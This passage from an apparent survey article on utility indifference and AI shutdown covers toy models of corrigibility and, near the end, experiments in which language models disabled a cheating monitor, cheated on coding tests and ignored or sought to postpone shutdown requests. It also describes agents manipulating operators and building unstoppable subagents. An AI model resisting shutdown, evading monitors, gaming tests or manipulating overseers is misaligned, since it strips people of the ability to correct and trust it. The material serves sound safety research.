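Effective disbelief discards the agent's rewards in any world where the chosen event happens. Someone whose winnings and losses don't count if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like someone who is certain of tails. As in 2010, the agent's actual beliefs stay accurate. The method requires an event the agent can't rig, and the counterfactual methods can't supply a substitute, because the agent would then disbelieve the substitute instead of the event itself. For the robot, the event is that nobody checks the attendee's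 ID. It acts as if a human will check every wristband, so it judges attendees by appearance.

The table includes seamless transition for comparison, though the next part explains it. The first row uses Armstrong and O'Rourke's totals, and the other rows follow from the same probabilities. All figures are in units of 1/600 per attendee.

| Reward | Wristbands by looks | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
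| Uncorrected | 298 | 594 |
| Policy counterfactual | 100 | 98 |
| Causal counterfactual | 1 | 0 |
| Effective disbelief | 1 | 0 |
| Seamless transition | −2 | −3 |

Each method reverses the robot's preference, but the margins are small. These margins come mainly from the penalty for mistakes, since the methods only remove the incentive to rig the wristbands. Without the penalty, the robot would have little or no reason to hand out the wristbands correctly.

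### Moving from one reward to another

Suppose designers want an agent to maximize a reward R until a certain time and another reward, R′, afterwards. If they simply pay R first and R′ later, the agent will neglect the long-term value of R and spend the first period preparing to earn R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke prevent this with a single corrective reward at the switch:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

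The history h is everything that has happened up to and including the first step after the switch. V*(R, h) is the most reward the agent could still expect from R, and V(R′, π, h) is the reward it expects from R′ under its own policy, π.

Their Theorem 17 shows that the agent's policy is optimal for R before the switch and optimal for R′ afterwards. Before the switch, the agent expects to earn V(R′, π, h) later and expects the correction to deduct the same amount. Only V*(R, h) remains, so the agent can do no better than follow the best policy for R. After the switch, the correction has already been applied, so the agent has only R′ left to earn. In the wristband robot's case, the correction cancels the drinks reward, so that reward can't influence what the robot does with the wristbands.

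The correction must use the agent's own model of the world. If the designers calculated that the agent would get a reward of 5 from R′ and deducted that amount, but the agent expected 8, it would expect to gain 3 from the switch. The other methods must also use the agent's model, since an event that is unriggable in the designers' model may be riggable in the agent's.

The correction also covers only changes to the agent's own reward. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) describes two self-driving cars training for a race on an icy track. When a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely and compensates it, so that it won't learn to avoid ice. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice. To prevent this, the correction has to apply to every agent affected. If a car with a 40 per cent chance of winning could guarantee victory by forcing its rival to brake, it must lose 0.6 when that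 happens, and the rival must gain 0.6.

### Which of the 2015 failures remain

The corrective reward prevents the agent from managing the news because it depends on what has actually happened. In the coin-toss example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that built the arm would still get 0 whenever the coin landed tails.

The policy and causal counterfactuals also prevent it if the agent cannot influence the events they use. Being unriggable is not quite enough. A commenter on "The best value indifference method so far" pointed out that an agent could build a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button. This might leave the probability of a press unchanged while letting the agent choose which outcomes coincide with a press, and an agent with a compound reward could benefit from that. Methods that make an agent disregard certain worlds also still lead to bad bets, since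 effective disbelief produces them by design.

The subagent problem remains, as Armstrong observed in the 2017 version. A seamlessly transitioning agent would be content to delete itself and hand control to a subagent that maximized R forever, because before the switch it expects the same total either way.

As a partial remedy, he considered deducting slightly less than the full value of R′. If the deduction is (1 − ε) × V(R′, π, h), the agent's expected total includes ε × V(R′, π, h), so the agent has some reason to protect its future ability to earn R′. In the earlier construction machinery example, setting ε at 0.001 would make the loss of 1,000 count as 1. That outweighs the gain of 0.01, so the agent keeps the stop feature.

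The drawback is that the agent no longer pursues only R before the switch. Armstrong proved that for any fixed ε above zero, some pair of rewards would lead the agent to choose the wrong action. If one action earned ε/2 under R and another earned 1 under R′, the agent would value the second at ε and choose it. With a shutdown button, the leftover amount would also make the agent care slightly whether anyone pressed it. Raising ε makes the agent protect the arrangement more strongly but follow its original reward less closely.

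Armstrong saw these methods as a complement to confinement, tripwires and emergency shutdown procedures, because designers could apply them without fully understanding the agent's reward. He hoped further research would go beyond indifference to full corrigibility.

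## How corrigibility researchers judged the approach, 2016 to 2026

According to Arbital's entry on utility indifference, Armstrong's 2010 report contained the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem, but the solution was flawed. The entry credits the objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, both co-authors of "Corrigibility". Their target is a formula that the page's revision history on LessWrong preserves. After a press, the agent's utility is U_S + θ, where:

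θ = max E[U_N | a] − max E[U_S | a]

Each maximum is the expected utility of the best available action, a, under that function. The entry's rule of thumb is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Problems arise when the agent acts more than once. If each later version of the agent recalculates θ, today's version will disapprove of the later versions' values. If today's version instead accounts for those later values in its plans, θ cancels any loss under U_S, as in the 2015 subagent failure, and the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown code.

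The formula differs from Armstrong's 2010 version, which has a single utility function and compares average values, not best achievable ones, across worlds that share a history up to the chance event X. But Armstrong's version also subtracts the value of the worlds where the signal gets through, so the corrected agent is just as unconcerned about how those worlds turn out. This mattered less in the 2010 proposal, where explosives shut the agent down, than it does if the agent has to carry out its own shutdown, when it matters a great deal.

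A commenter on the Arbital page objected more broadly that corrigibility was supposed to follow from something like intellectual humility, and that indifference only treated the symptoms of lacking it.

### Treating the button as set from outside

One way to avoid the minus sign is to give the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 0.75 for U_N if nobody presses the button and 0.25 for U_S if somebody does. The agent then gains nothing by changing the odds of a press, but it can still "manage the news", treating its choices as if they changed the odds of events they don't affect. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and acts as if this had cut the chance of an impact to 25 per cent.

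The researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a remedy that uses the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(pressed) means that something outside the agent's model sets the button to "pressed", whatever would normally have caused a press. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call the resulting method causal indifference. In their version, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes:

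E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)]

This fixes both of the 2015 failures. In the coin-toss example, the calculation overrides the button-pressing arm and the coin stays fair, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. In the construction example, leaving out the stop feature raises the first term from 100 to 100.01 and lowers the second from 0 to −1,000. Nothing cancels the loss, so the agent keeps the feature.

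An agent using this rule plans with the wrong probabilities. The Arbital entry reports a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world a very low probability. People usually press a shutdown button for a reason. If they pressed it only when the laboratory was on fire, the agent would still prepare for a shutdown in a laboratory that was probably not on fire. The equal weights in Carey and Everitt's version add another distortion, because the agent would give up 1 unit of U_N to gain 1.01 units of U_S even if the chance of a press were one in a million.

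### Two toy models

Other researchers tested indifference in toy environments. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered it as a backup for systems that learn what people want by observing them. Even without indifference, such a system has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence that stopping is better. Carey showed that a programming error can remove this reason.

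In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, but only the human knows which. One time in ten, the system has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The resulting −50 outcomes take 2.5 off the human's average payoff, more than all the other cases can add. A hard-wired shutdown command makes the average positive again, at 0.9, but only if the system cannot avoid the situations in which the command works.

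Carey then set the reward for shutting down equal to the future reward the system would expect if it continued. If avoiding the button slightly reduced its expected reward, the faulty system let people shut it down. If avoiding the button brought a small gain, perhaps because the button's parts had another use, the system avoided it and the human lost again. Carey also considered keeping the system exactly indifferent at all times, but then nothing would determine what it did. If the human broke every tie, the system would defer to the human whenever shutdown was an option, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system. Carey left the problem unresolved.

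Holtman (2020) was more optimistic in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which simulated an all-knowing agent in charge of a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1. The agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction term, it lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. It never lobbied once Holtman added a correction term calculated at the moment of the press, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

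Holtman claims that the full design meets all five desiderata, including the one about subagents, and attributes the 2015 failure partly to how Soares and colleagues modelled the agent. Their agent's utility function sat outside the world, where nothing could damage it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman put the function inside the world. The correction deducts what an agent with an intact U_S would achieve after the button is pressed. If the agent damages its own U_S, its later results get worse but the deduction stays the same, so it has a reason to avoid the damage. In the simulations, the agent refused changes that would have altered its behaviour.

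This formula protects the agent's own goals better than anything else. Machinery that could not stop would reduce both the actual results and the deduction, so the loss would still cancel out. Holtman needed further measures for richer versions of the toy world, and later described an agent that met all the desiderata but was still less corrigible than people would want.

The simulations also reproduced the weakness that Carey had found. The agent left the button alone if disabling it reduced car production in that time step by 1 per cent, but was willing to disable it if doing so raised production by 1 per cent. It would also delete its correction term in exchange for six extra petrol cars. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the number needed to about 5,000, but Holtman warned that a very high penalty would lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against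 remote dangers, such as giant meteorites.

### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt gave the most exact account of what indifference achieves. Their model includes the human's own utility, which the 2015 model left out, and so allows them to ask whether the human is better off. They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties:

- **Obedience:** the agent and its subagents shut down whenever the human asks.
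- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero.

Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a well-informed human would not dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that any policy with all three properties benefits the human on average.

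They accept that utility indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the human's instruction. Their Proposition 16 shows that it also leads to good shutdown behaviour if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever the agent's early behaviour is the best for U_N on the assumption that nobody requests shutdown, the human remains vigilant.
2. After any such behaviour, the agent is still able to obey.
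3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of each possible instruction.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down is harmless on average.

With these in place, a large enough penalty for failing to shut down makes the agent obey. Carey and Everitt call this guarantee weak instructability, and it covers only requests that could occur under the agent's policy.

Much of the difficulty lies in the conditions. Requiring that the agent can still obey assumes away the subagent problem, since an agent that has built unstoppable machinery can no longer shut everything down. Causal indifference needs only some obedient policy to exist, because the agent then has a reason to find it. It also works when some instructions have no chance of occurring, and gives the full guarantee instead of the weak one.

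Both methods still depend on the human operator remaining vigilant, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which the operator does not. A system can manipulate its operator, who is equally likely to want it to shut down or to continue. The operator always gives the right instruction if not manipulated, but after manipulation may want a shutdown and fail to request it, a loss of 4. Manipulation also raises the system's ordinary reward. Under either kind of indifference, the system manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The operator's average result is −1/4, no better than if the system had shut down.

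The system in this example manipulates the operator for a reason other than avoiding shutdown, and the operator's judgement suffers as a side effect. A chatbot rewarded for long conversations might do the same if flattery kept people talking and also made them less likely to end the conversation.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximizes reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as strict constraints. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true values, and designers who could specify those would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the constraints with other methods, and think indifference might help remove incentives to lie.

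### Giving up exact indifference

Any solution to the shutdown problem has to break at least one of the conditions that Thornley's theorems assume, so proposals can be compared by which conditions they break. Armstrong's method breaks the condition that an agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available. Thornley thinks this "shows some promise", but cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

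Without a correction, indifference is rare. Thornley describes an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it can rank every pair of outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long run, and it prefers one of the two runs in the rest.

Thornley instead favours an agent that cannot rank every pair of options. It would have no preference between a short run and a long one, and a small improvement to either would not give it one. With exact indifference, a small improvement does create a preference, which is why a 1 per cent gain in production was enough to sway Holtman's agent.

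Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this robustness has a serious drawback. Following Thornley's plan, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to choose at random between the available run lengths and to collect as many coins as they could within each. If pressing a button extended a run from two steps to five, such an agent would press it only some of the time, no matter how many coins it could collect in the extra steps.

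Thorstad also questions the problem itself, and drops the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because people might want an agent to encourage shutdown if it was about to cause a catastrophe. Thornley's theorems assume that the agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent with some respect for people's wishes would care about the tampering once they had asked it to stop, and would take their request as a warning. Armstrong, however, designed indifference for an AI whose motives its makers do not understand, so they could not count on that respect.

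Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, reject indifference and propose making shutdown an AI's only final goal. The developers would lock the shutdown button in a safe and give the AI access in return for useful work. If it learned to hack the safe, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. Goldstein and Robinson concede that indifference is better at avoiding manipulation, since their AI would have a reason to provoke people into switching it off. They think developers could manage this, for example by responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown. They also argue that rewarding an AI for shutting down would be considerably easier than training it to have the precise balance of goals that indifference requires.

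### Rewards without a correction term

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to keep the benefits of indifference without compensating the agent for shutdown. Hudson first lets the agent refuse any change to its goals, including shutdown, without penalty. The agent's new reward for each action is the long-run reward it would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all changes. It receives this reward even if it accepts the changes, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximizes only the reward for its current action, so it has no reason to protect future reward.

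In Hudson's example, an agent can either go directly to a target, risking a shutdown request on the way, or take a detour to disable such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, a request comes half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
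| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. The formula contains no U_S and subtracts nothing. The prediction also assumes that the agent refuses requests, not that nobody makes them, so the agent can't manage the news by linking requests to bad luck.

Hudson says that the method meets four of the five desiderata and that an extension covers subagents. Since the agent still plans as if no change will take effect, it has no reason of its own to keep its subagents stoppable. The extension therefore penalizes it for building agents that would not accept changes, and the penalty is larger than anything it could gain by building them. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create such agents, which leaves the extension open to Soares and colleagues' objection to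 penalties. Hudson also notes that the method doesn't discourage tampering when the agent loses nothing by it, so the designers must make sure that the agent always loses something by tampering.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that a single reward function cannot meet all five desiderata. The proof assumes that an agent earns nothing after shutdown, that some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and that the agent can rewire itself to receive more than twice the normal maximum reward at every step. Under these conditions, an agent that maximizes total reward will rewire itself. Because the reward after shutdown is fixed at zero, the proof leaves out the kind of compensation Armstrong proposed, so it applies more to ordinary reward maximization than to indifference. Nayebi separately objects that indifference doesn't ensure honesty or make subagents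 corrigible.

Nayebi's solution uses five utility functions, one each for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure of deference or honesty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, likewise propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, though they acknowledge that this would be hard for a system to learn from examples of people's preferences.

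### Trained language models

A language model has no written utility function to correct, so developers can apply these proposals to it only through training or instructions. Hudson suggests training a network to predict its own long-run reward and then rewarding it according to those predictions, which Hudson expects to encourage corrigible behaviour even in a model that isn't well described as pursuing a goal. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning the five functions lead to only a small chance of failure, but developers still have to work out whether the training data cover enough situations. Carey and Everitt point out that their definition concerns behaviour, so people can test it without looking inside the system.

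Hudson has tried the transformation on three language models, but only by describing the new goal in a prompt. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time without the transformation and 1 per cent of the time with it. With the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat about 92 per cent of the time, much as Armstrong's corrected agent still defects.

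Current models usually stop when asked, even without such a goal. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. On average, the models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the type of work. Qwen 3.8 27B did worst, failing to comply 11.7 per cent of the time on a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 complied every time on those tasks when it could check the requests, but ignored 23 per cent of them when it could not.

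This partly supports Thorstad, who attributes much of the resistance in earlier experiments to unclear instructions. But in recorded sessions with real developers, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model confirmed the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not submitted its finished work.
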